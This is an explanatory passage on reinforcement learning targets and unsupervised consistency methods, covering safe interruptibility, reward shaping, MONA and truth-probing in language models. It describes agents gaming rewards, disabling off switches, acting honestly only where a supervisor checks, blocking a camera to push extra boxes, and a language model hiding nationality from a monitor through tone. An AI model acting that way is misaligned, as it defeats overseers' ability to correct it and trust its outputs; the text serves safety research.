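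These points were real, so the agent was not exploiting errors in its own estimates. Lapuschkin and colleagues remark that it was doing what the update rule trains it to do. They also use heatmaps to argue that the agent tracked its progress from icons on the screen. That inference has the usual weakness of saliency maps, but anyone watching the game can see the nudging. Whether the nudging counts as a failure depends on what the designers wanted. It is an excellent strategy for getting the highest score, but it would be useless on a physical pinball table.

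### Clipped rewards and lost lives

DQN trains on clipped rewards rather than the game's actual score, so it may not learn the intended behaviour even if the score is exactly the right goal. Dividing every reward by the same positive number would leave the best policy unchanged, but clipping shrinks large rewards more than small ones, so it can change which policy is best.

In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet earns 10 points and a ghost that has turned blue earns at least 200. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) notes that blue ghosts carry the highest reward under the standard scoring. Suppose the agent has time to eat either three pellets, for 30 points, or one blue ghost, for 200. After clipping, each reward counts as 1, so the pellets are worth 3 and the ghost 1, and an agent with perfect values for the clipped game would eat the pellets.

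Using the raw score has its own problems. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained Atari agents on unclipped scores with evolution strategies, a method that randomly changes a network's weights and moves towards the versions that score highest. Their best Space Invaders agent hit the valuable mother ship every time it appeared. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to where enemies appear to collect points for killing them, but it could not detect when the invincibility ran out. The researchers observe that unclipped rewards sometimes draw the agent to big prizes at the expense of the game's main aim. Their method doesn't use the Bellman equation, so this is not a direct test of how clipping affects DQN.

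DQN also changes the task by treating a lost life as the end of the episode. Suppose the agent can grab a prize worth 1 and lose a life, or play safe for no reward, and the next screen is worth 10 whichever it chooses. With a discount factor of 0.99, playing safe is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. If the episode continues after a lost life, grabbing the prize is worth 1 + 9.9 = 10.9, so the agent will grab it. If the lost life ends the episode, grabbing the prize is worth only 1, so the agent will play safe.

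Neither rule values a life correctly. If play continues after a lost life, the loss makes the game end sooner, but with two lives left that each last a minute, that end is about 1,800 decisions away. At γ = 0.99, a reward that distant counts for about one 70-millionth as much as an immediate one, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid losing a life until its last. Under DQN's rule, the agent treats every life as its last, so it won't sacrifice one to earn more points later.

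The designers would rather not see some of those trades. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let their agents keep playing after losing a life so that they could learn strategies spanning several lives. In Q*bert, one agent stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. Killing the enemy earned enough points for a new life, so the agent did this over and over. DQN's rule would have credited the jump only with the points it earned directly. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) gives a different account, in which the game did not count the jump as a lost life, so the rule would have made no difference.

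*Trial without Error* (2017) describes a similar trick in Road Runner. Agents learn to die at a precise moment so that they repeat part of the first level, where they earn more than on the harder second level. Ending the episode when the agent dies would remove this incentive too.

### Which next action goes into the target

Q-learning's target uses the best action in the next state. *Sarsa*, a closely related algorithm, uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes there:

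Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

Sarsa: r + γQ(s′,a′)

SARSA is named after the state, action, reward, next state and next action used in its update. When the values are stored in a table, SARSA and Q-learning both converge to Q∗ if the agent keeps trying every action but explores less and less often. The choice between them matters when a person sometimes overrides the agent.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it earns more. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Here is a simplified version. Sorting pays 0.6 and ends the day. Going outside pays nothing at first, but carrying a box in then pays 1 and ends the day. If the person interrupts, the robot performs the action "stop", which pays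 0 and also ends the day. With γ = 0.9, the learned values of going outside are

Q-learning: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Sarsa: 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 0.45

The robot trained with Q-learning goes outside, because the value of going out is 0.9 and the value of staying in is 0.6. The one trained with Sarsa stays in and sorts boxes, so nobody interrupts it. Staying in is harmless, but an agent with more options might avoid interruptions by disabling the off switch.

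The difference depends on how the program records the interruption. If it recorded that the robot chose to carry a box and received 0, the value of carrying would average 0.5, and Q-learning would also value going outside at 0.45. Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy rather than an event in the environment.

### When an agent is safely interruptible

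In the formal version, the agent in state s follows an imposed policy with probability θ × I(s) and its own policy otherwise. I(s) is the strength of the call for an interruption, from 0 to 1. θ, which is part of the agent's program, is the probability that the agent complies with a full-strength call.

An agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't stop its own policy from becoming optimal for the uninterrupted task. For any rule about when to interrupt and any imposed policy, there must be some way of raising θ towards 1 for which this holds. In the strong form of the definition, the gap in value between the agent's own policy and the best one, measured in the situations the interrupted agent actually reaches, shrinks to zero. In the weak form, only the gap's average over time does.

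Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense. They assume the conditions of Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem and an environment where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent's own policy must become greedy over time, and the interrupted agent must still try every action in every state infinitely often.

The last condition prevents θ from being fixed at 1. If the person stopped the robot every time it went outside, the robot would never learn what reward it gets for carrying a box. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − c/log t after t steps, with c a constant no larger than 1 and exploration fading at a similar rate. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of full-strength calls after a million steps. A smaller c lowers this figure but also gives the agent less experience of uninterrupted play. Either drawback could be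 serious for a real emergency button, and the researchers leave open whether θ can rise faster.

The proof that Sarsa fails uses two states and γ = 0.5. The agent can get a reward of 0.9 per step by staying in the first state, or 1 per step by moving through both. Interruptions happen only in the second state, where they force an action that gives no reward. Without interruptions, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2. Once the agent complies with interruptions at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first state.

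A small change to the update fixes this. When someone interrupts the agent, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the imposed action. The researchers call this version *Safe Sarsa* and prove that it is safely interruptible under the same conditions.

DQN's target uses the same maximum as Q-learning's, but the theorem covers only values stored in a table. A network could still get the values wrong, because interruptions reduce the data on the actions they prevent. The result also assumes that the reward is correct. If the behavior a person is trying to stop is rewarded, an agent that learns as if it will never be interrupted again will keep returning to that behavior.

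### Agents whose actions someone else modifies

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to any case where the executed action may differ from the one the policy chose, for example because of a supervisor, a safety filter or a damaged motor. In their model, the probability of each executed action depends on the state and on the agent's whole policy, so a supervisor can check what the agent would do in other states before deciding whether to step in.

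An agent could escape such modifications by moving to states where they are rarer, as when it disables an off switch. It could also adapt its policy so that the supervisor lets it through. Langlois and Everitt show which of these each training method encourages:

- *Q-learning* encourages neither. Its values converge to those of the environment without modifications, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.
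- *Virtual Sarsa*, which draws the next action from the agent's own policy as Safe Sarsa does, converges to the same values.
- *Empirical Sarsa*, which uses the executed action, takes account of modifications at later steps but not at the current one. It therefore encourages the agent to move to states with fewer modifications.
- *Direct reward maximization*, for example by evolution strategies, encourages both kinds of escape.

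Virtual Sarsa ignores modifications even though it learns on-policy. It is a counterexample to researchers' earlier suspicion that what mattered was whether an algorithm learns off-policy, as Q-learning does. For empirical Sarsa, the equations may have no solution. The supervisor's reaction to each policy can change the values so that they call for a different policy, leaving no policy consistent with its own values. If a solution exists, the algorithm converges to it under the usual conditions.

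One of their experiments has a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulation. The agent first chooses between doing a task in the simulation and doing it in reality. In either place it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In the simulation, honesty pays 0 and exploiting pays 1, and in reality they pay 2 and 3. But if the agent enters reality with a policy that would exploit the simulation, the supervisor aborts the task, for a reward of −3. All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same policy:

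| Algorithm | Where it chooses to go | In the simulation | In reality | Reward for that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Honest | Exploits | 3 |

Evolution strategies earned the most by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking. Q-learning did worst because the supervisor caught it every time it entered reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that this result is still better for safety because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

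Ignoring modifications is not always safe. In a second environment, a supervisor may stop the agent on the way to its goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In a third, a bottle of whisky on the path gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later actions random. The Q-learning agent left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while agents trained with empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch but avoided the whisky. None of the algorithms tested produced an agent that behaved correctly in both environments.

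A designer can sometimes fix this by changing what the program records. If it stores the action the drunken agent chose and not the random one it performed, the effect of the whisky becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. In the warehouse, the same kind of change made Q-learning avoid interruptions. The fix works only if the modification depends solely on what the agent would do in the current state, so it doesn't work for the supervisor with the simulation, who looks at the rest of the policy.

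### Added rewards that leave the best policy alone

When the true reward is rare, designers often add smaller ones for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved which added rewards are always harmless. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. Along any path from a state s₀, the discounted sum of these additions is

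[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because everything after the first Φ(s₀) cancels. (Φ must be bounded, and it must be 0 at the end of an episode.) Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. The optimal action values become Q∗(s,a) − Φ(s), which leaves the order of the actions in each state unchanged.

The theorem also has a converse. Any added reward that depends on the state, action and next state but does not have this form will change the best policy for some combination of environment and original reward. Such a bonus may be harmless in a particular game, but nobody can be sure of that without knowing the game.

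A short loop shows how a bonus can go wrong. An agent at A can step to B. From B it can finish, which pays 1 and ends the episode, or step back to A for nothing. With γ = 0.9, finishing is worth 0.9 from A. Now the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for each step from A to B, to reward progress. From A, the two strategies are worth

finish: 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2

circle forever: 0.3 + 0.81 × 0.3 + 0.81² × 0.3 + … = 0.3/0.19 ≈ 1.58

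The best policy is now never to finish. At γ = 0.9, circling gives a higher return than finishing whenever the bonus exceeds about 0.21. At DQN's γ of 0.99, a bonus of just over 0.02 is enough, because bonuses from later laps are discounted less.

Using a potential Φ removes the problem. With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 0.3, the step to B adds 0.27 to the reward, and leaving B in either direction subtracts 0.3. A lap therefore adds 0.27 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0. Finishing from A is still worth 0.27 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.9.

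*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects several real cases of this kind. In one, researchers training teams of agents to fight in the game StarCraft II rewarded them for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units have shields that recover over time, and the agents learned to let those units recover and then damage them again instead of finishing them off. A potential that falls as the enemy's health and shields rise would have prevented this, because each recovery would have subtracted about as much from the agents' reward as the next round of damage added.

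The collection also includes CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race. The game's own designers had set the points, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

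### Rewards passed back to the steps that set them up

Circling needs no preparation, but other ways of gaming a reward take several steps, and the early steps may earn no reward. Training on the Bellman equation teaches those steps the same way it teaches an agent to walk down a corridor towards an exit. It passes the value of the reward back to the steps that made it possible, whether or not the designers meant to encourage them.

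In a grid world called Camera Dropbox, for example, the agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, but it is meant to push in only one. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, and each step carries a penalty of 0.01. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, the episode continues and it can push two boxes in. Suppose that blocking the camera takes four steps, pushing in each box takes another four, and there is no discounting. The intended behaviour then has a return of 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, while blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes has a return of 2 − 0.12 = 1.88. The four steps spent blocking the camera earn only penalties, yet the correct value of the first is higher than that of the first step of the intended route.

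*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, that removes this incentive. The paper uses "reward hacking" for behavior that earns a high reward but that the designer would not want, and calls it *multi-step* if it takes at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. The usual remedy is to notice the bad behavior and change the reward. This fails when people can't recognize the behavior as bad, but MONA doesn't require anyone to recognize it.

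In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. Under MONA it maximizes

r + A(s,a)

where A is the *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. This amounts to setting γ to 0 and replacing the value of the next state with someone's forecast. No reward from a later step ever flows back to an earlier one. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why each step is worth taking. In Camera Dropbox, the overseer doesn't have to realize that a box in front of the camera is a form of tampering. It is enough that moving the box there doesn't look useful.

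Farquhar and colleagues also prove, in a formal model of incentives, that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the approval its current action receives, for instance by making a poor action look good to the person rating it.

### How MONA performed

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in Camera Dropbox and in two tasks for a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the language tasks, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also trained the first.

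In the first task, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for valid and correct tests, and another for the share of tests its code passed. The reward did not depend on whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. It received more reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests. The model was already strong at programming, so the researchers had to prompt it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected the training in subtle ways.

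The second task was to judge loan applications without regard to nationality. The model first rewrote each application without mentioning nationality, a monitor checked the rewrite, and the model then decided from the rewrite alone. The researchers built the data so that the right answer always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, and the monitor rarely flagged a rewrite. The tone of the rewrites revealed the nationality. For a Welsh applicant who should be accepted, the model described income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an English applicant, it described the same figures as leaving very little disposable income.

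To check that nationality caused the decisions, the researchers changed it in each application and kept everything else, including the right answer, the same. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while MONA's, which was about the best possible without using nationality, did not change. The monitor probably did not cause the model to hide the information, because the model still hid it when the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward and so rewarded mentioning nationality. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

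In Camera Dropbox, the researchers could vary the agent's horizon, the number of steps over which it maximized reward. With an accurate approval signal, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the task properly, while agents that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval signal, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without tampering at some horizons.

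### What MONA costs

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing it on outcomes. A frozen copy of a model completed each application from the summary, and the result was used as the summary's approval. The model being trained soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because the frozen copy responded to it. A similar problem arises when an overseer asks a very accurate forecaster whether an action will earn a high reward. The forecaster may predict the reward without revealing that it comes from cheating.

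MONA does not prevent gaming that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge it properly.

The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the reward for winning is exactly right. Giving up such strategies makes more sense when the reward may be wrong and a baffling strategy could be either brilliant or harmful. In 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought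 monitoring and patching were enough. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also acknowledges that the method reduces performance and that a very capable agent could still exploit the overseer's approval.

In practice the overseer would often be another trained model, which makes its own mistakes. Heath (2026) tested this in the grid world in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the original researchers' released data, a neural network with ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and did the task properly in 7.7%. With MONA and exact approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath replaced the exact approval with classifiers trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behavior or to tampering. The best agent trained this way never tampered, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

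The absence of tampering in Heath's experiments is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agents could hardly push one box into the hole, so they were unlikely to manage the longer sequence of moves needed to block the camera. They trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. With longer training, they might have learned to do the task or to block the camera.

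## Can consistency pick out the right answer without an outside signal?

An agent that exploits a badly chosen reward is still learning from something outside its own predictions. If it could also choose the reward, it could take any table of values and set the reward for each step to Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′). The Bellman equation would then hold everywhere, whichever table the agent started with, so the equation could not rule out any of them.

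Researchers have trained networks on consistency conditions in which the reward is missing or replaced by a prediction. Some useless solutions satisfy these conditions perfectly, so training needs something besides the condition to avoid those solutions.

### Two views of one picture

An image network turns a picture into a list of numbers that other programs can use, for instance to recognize objects. One way to train it without labels is to make two versions of each picture, by cropping it or changing its colors, and reward the network for giving matching outputs for both. A network that outputs the same numbers for every picture meets this goal perfectly, but its outputs are useless because they don't distinguish one picture from another. Researchers call this *collapse*.

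Contrastive methods, such as SimCLR, prevent collapse with an objective that also pushes apart the outputs for different pictures, so a constant output scores badly. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, showed that a network can avoid collapse without this push. In their method, SimSiam, an encoder turns the two views into lists z₁ and z₂ of 2,048 numbers each. A small second network, the predictor, turns z₁ into p₁. Training moves p₁ towards z₂ while treating z₂ as a constant, then does the same with the views swapped. The loss is −1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and higher otherwise.

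Chen and He trained SimSiam on ImageNet pictures without using the labels. They then froze the encoder and used the labels to train a simple classifier on its outputs to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object. The classifier was right 67.7% of the time. When they let the gradient flow through z₂ as well and changed nothing else, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as random guessing. The second network's loss had quickly dropped to −1, lower than the first network's, and its outputs no longer varied from picture to picture.

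Stopping the gradient changes the path that training takes from its random starting weights, but it doesn't change the loss of any given network. A constant output still has a loss of −1, and a network that has collapsed has no gradient to move it away from that output.

The stopped gradient is also not enough by itself. Without the predictor, accuracy was again 0.1%. One half of the loss then moves z₁ towards a fixed z₂, and the other half moves z₂ towards a fixed z₁. Together they move both lists as they would move without the stopped gradient, but at half the speed. A predictor with fixed random weights also failed, but the loss stayed high, so the cause was not collapse.

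Chen and He suggest that SimSiam in effect alternates between assigning each picture a target list and training the encoder to produce that list from any view of the picture. For a fixed encoder, the best target under squared error is the average output over all views. DQN similarly fits a frozen set of targets and then replaces them. But a constant encoder and constant targets also fit each other perfectly, so the alternation alone can't explain why SimSiam doesn't collapse. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) attributes the lack of collapse to the part of the update that is the same for all pictures. In SimSiam, this part reduces whatever the outputs have in common, which keeps them spread out. In a mirrored version, it strengthens what they have in common, and the outputs collapse.

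BYOL, an earlier method, has the closest equivalent to a target network, since it takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of the network. BYOL's designers thought this copy was important for preventing collapse because accuracy fell to 0.3% without it. But SimSiam has no such copy, and BYOL's designers later reached 66.9% without one after making the predictor's learning rate ten times larger. So the delay isn't essential, just as it wasn't for the 2013 version of DQN.

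The main difference is that DQN's targets include observed rewards, so a constant value c satisfies the Bellman equation only if every reward equals (1 − γ)c. In SimSiam, every constant output is a perfect solution. Its only outside information is the pictures and the designers' choice of how to alter them. That choice determines what the network learns to ignore. If the designers alter the colors, for example, the outputs may become less useful for telling ripe fruit from unripe.

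### A world model and values that agree

An agent with a learned model of its environment can apply the Bellman equation to imagined steps, as in the Dyna approach. The reward in the equation is then the model's prediction, r̂. Gregory Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, call a model and a value function self-consistent if, for every state s,

v(s) = E[ r̂ + γv(s′) ]

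where v(s) is the predicted return from s under the agent's policy, and the model supplies the next state s′ as well as the reward. The true model and the true values satisfy this equation. So does a model that predicts no reward anywhere, combined with values of 0.

Dyna adjusts only the values to fit the model. Gregory Farquhar and colleagues adjusted the model too, and compared three ways of doing it. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 1, the current state s and the next state both have a value of 2, and γ is 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, which is 0.8 above v(s).

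- The *residual* update raises v(s) and lowers the predicted reward and v(s′).
- The *direct* update holds the target at 2.8 and raises v(s). If s is itself an imagined state, the update can also change the model's prediction of which state the agent reaches. It never changes the predicted rewards.
- The *reverse* update holds v(s) at 2 and lowers the target, by changing the predicted reward, the predicted next state and v(s′).

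The direct update applies a semi-gradient update to a model as well as to values. All three updates ran alongside ordinary training on real steps, because the researchers thought from the start that self-consistency was not enough. They write that a useful model and value function must still be grounded in the real environment.

They first tried the updates on small random environments with values stored in tables. In predicting the returns of a random policy, the direct update learned faster than Dyna, the residual update made no useful difference, and the reverse update did harm. In finding a good policy, the differences were smaller, but the direct update still did best.

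In tests on Sokoban and five Atari games, adding the direct update to a version of Muesli, an agent that learns with a neural network model, made learning more efficient in all but one of the six environments. The reverse update helped in several of them, while the residual update performed poorly. Dyna also lowered performance, so adding imagined steps doesn't always help. On the full set of 57 Atari games, the direct update modestly improved the median score, and it also improved play in Go on a small board.

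Gregory Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the residual update drew the model towards trivial solutions, at the expense of what it had to learn from real steps. The results fit this explanation, but they are weaker evidence than Chen and He's measurements of collapse in the network's outputs. Residual updates are also slow for other reasons. The direct update has an extra safeguard because it leaves the reward predictions to be trained only on real rewards. This safeguard can't be the whole explanation, though, since the reverse update changes the predicted rewards and still helped in several games.

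Another test shows how much the agent depends on those rewards. The researchers added random errors to the initial reward predictions in the small environments. As the errors grew, the direct update got worse faster than Dyna did. A wrong reward prediction can corrupt the values in both methods, but with the direct update it can also corrupt the model's predictions of what happens next, which further corrupts the values.

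### Looking for what a language model holds true

A language model may produce a false statement, for example by imitating a common misconception, even if its internal activity contains the information that the statement is false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read the truth from that activity without using labels for which statements were true. They called their method *contrast-consistent search* (CCS).

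CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It runs both through the language model and records the activations, the numbers inside the network. A probe, which is a weighted sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, then assigns each text a probability of being true. With p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

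[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. On its own, it allows the degenerate solution of answering 0.5 to everything. The second term penalizes this by requiring one of the probabilities to be close to 0. The second term alone would also allow a degenerate solution, because the probe could call every text false.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
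|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could still reach a loss of 0 by accepting every text that ends in "Yes" and rejecting every text that ends in "No". To prevent this, CCS subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and does the same for the "No" texts. The probe's weighted sum then has the same average over both groups, so it can't be high for every "Yes" text and low for every "No" text.

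The last two rows of the table show that swapping true and false throughout leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss alone can't determine which reading is correct. Burns and colleagues reported the more accurate of the two readings, which takes one bit of information from the labels. They also describe a way to choose between the readings that in principle needs no labels.

On ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five language models. A sixth model was left out of the average because it had been trained on most of those sets. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment to balance the two answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with the correct labels gave 83.7%. Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. For UnifiedQA, the model this affected most, direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while CCS stayed above 80%.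 This was the hoped-for result, since a misleading prompt should change what a model outputs more than what it knows.

### Any yes-or-no feature fits

Burns and colleagues justified the loss by arguing that truth has a special structure that few other features of a language model are likely to share. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't capture any such structure. Suppose a feature h is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is 0. With 20 questions, there are about a million ways to assign the answers, and all of them have a loss of 0.

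A second theorem covers probes whose loss isn't perfect. A probe can be made to match any set of answers without changing its loss, by replacing both of its probabilities with 1 minus themselves wherever it disagrees with those answers. For instance, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which flips the answer. The loss stays the same only if the original formula is first corrected for a bias towards low probabilities.

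These theorems show that the loss doesn't single out one feature, but they don't show that a probe will learn an arbitrary one. A weighted sum of activations may not be able to represent every feature, and training may favor some over others. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see what CCS would find.

In one experiment, the task was to tell whether a film review was positive. Researchers randomly added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes instead separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts perfectly. Two simpler methods that don't use the consistency loss did the same. One looks for the direction in which the activations vary most, and the other looks for two natural clusters.

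*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains that CCS can pick up a word that appears in both texts of a pair because a language model can represent combinations of features. For example, one direction in its activations might stand for "positive with Banana, or negative with Shed". Like truth, that combination is present in exactly one text of each pair.

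Real data rarely contain such an obvious distraction, so Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues ran another experiment in which a character called Alice gave her opinion of each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, without representing an opinion. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half the CCS probes reproduced those wrong answers, although they differed from the others only in their random starting weights. Laurito and colleagues could not replicate this result on three other models.

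### Whether truth stands out

A defender of CCS can accept the theorems but argue that training tends to find prominent, or *salient*, features first. If truth is one of the most salient features in the activations, a probe may find it before the many others that fit equally well. Burns and colleagues reported some evidence for this, since taking the direction of greatest variation often worked too. A defender can also argue that only a few features behave like truth, so a researcher could find them all and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge.

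Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues doubt that only a few features are as consistent as knowledge. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs is about as consistent as knowledge, so adding more rules of logic to the loss would not separate them from it. The salience argument is also hard to rely on, because changing the prompt's wording can change which feature is most prominent. For one of the models tested, instructions to take each question literally made the probes noticeably more accurate on questions designed around common misconceptions.

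The two sides have evidence for different claims. On ordinary benchmarks, truth is often prominent enough to find. The Banana experiment shows that finding it depends mostly on that prominence and little on the consistency loss.

Laurito and colleagues accept this and try to remove the distractions first. They average the activations of the two texts in each pair, which keeps what the texts share, such as the word "Banana", and largely cancels what distinguishes a true answer from a false one. They then group similar averages and subtract the means within each group instead of over the whole dataset. With distracting words present, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained on labels. They point out that the method does not help distinguish a model's knowledge from its simulation of someone else's. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues mention an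 earlier modification of the loss that improved accuracy even though the probabilities clustered around 0.5, which makes it doubtful that they are probabilities of truth in any ordinary sense.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, argue that CCS performs poorly because so many features satisfy simple logic. Their method, *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), makes more use of what the language model learned from human text. It looks for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another, then trains the model on them. The score of a set of labels is

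U = α × (sum of log P(label | its text and all the other labeled examples)) − (number of contradictions)

Here P is the probability the language model gives to a label after seeing the other examples in its prompt, and α is a weight that starts at 50. Suppose the model has labeled "honesty is more harmless than lying" as true. It should then give a higher probability to "true" for "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", because the same idea of harmlessness explains both labels. The model's knowledge of what "harmless" means also helps with the ambiguity in CCS, because swapping true and false throughout makes the labels less likely.

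The degenerate solution is to give every text the same label. After a long list of examples all marked "true", the model will confidently predict another "true". The penalty for contradictions is meant to prevent this, but a calculation with invented probabilities suggests it can be too weak. Suppose four statements form two contradictory pairs. If all four are labeled true, the model might give each label a probability of 0.99, while sensible labels might get 0.8 each. The sums of the logarithms are −0.04 and −0.89, and multiplying them by α gives −2 and −45. The formula counts each contradiction twice, once in each order, so calling everything true scores −2 − 4 = −6, still far better than the −45 for sensible labels.

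Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly. It starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or revises one at a time. When two labels contradict each other, it tries every consistent combination for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score. It accepts a change that raises the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on.

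For comparisons, the repair doesn't allow "A is better" and "B is better" to get the same label, because exactly one of them must be true. For mathematics problems, the rule is only that two different answers can't both be correct. Marking every solution wrong satisfies this rule, so something else has to keep the search from doing that. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency checks, the search almost always ended up giving every example the same label on comparisons of chatbot answers, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

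The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new examples. The last column is for models trained on the labels supplied with each dataset. For the chatbot comparisons, one crowdworker labeled each example.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Judging answers (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Comparing chatbot answers (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
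| Guessing which blogger is male | not tested | 79.7 | 80.5 |

People got only about 60% right on the last task, so ICM can draw out an ability that human labelers lack. Wen and colleagues also used ICM labels to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers, and then used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels. It was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and code.

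To show where ICM fails, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. ICM had to judge which of two poems was better, and did no better than chance. Labels based on this preference are perfectly consistent, but nothing in the language model's training connects mentioning the sun with quality. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post about an earlier version, they add that people still have to supply a task description or a set of principles, because ICM gives them limited control over the resulting behavior.

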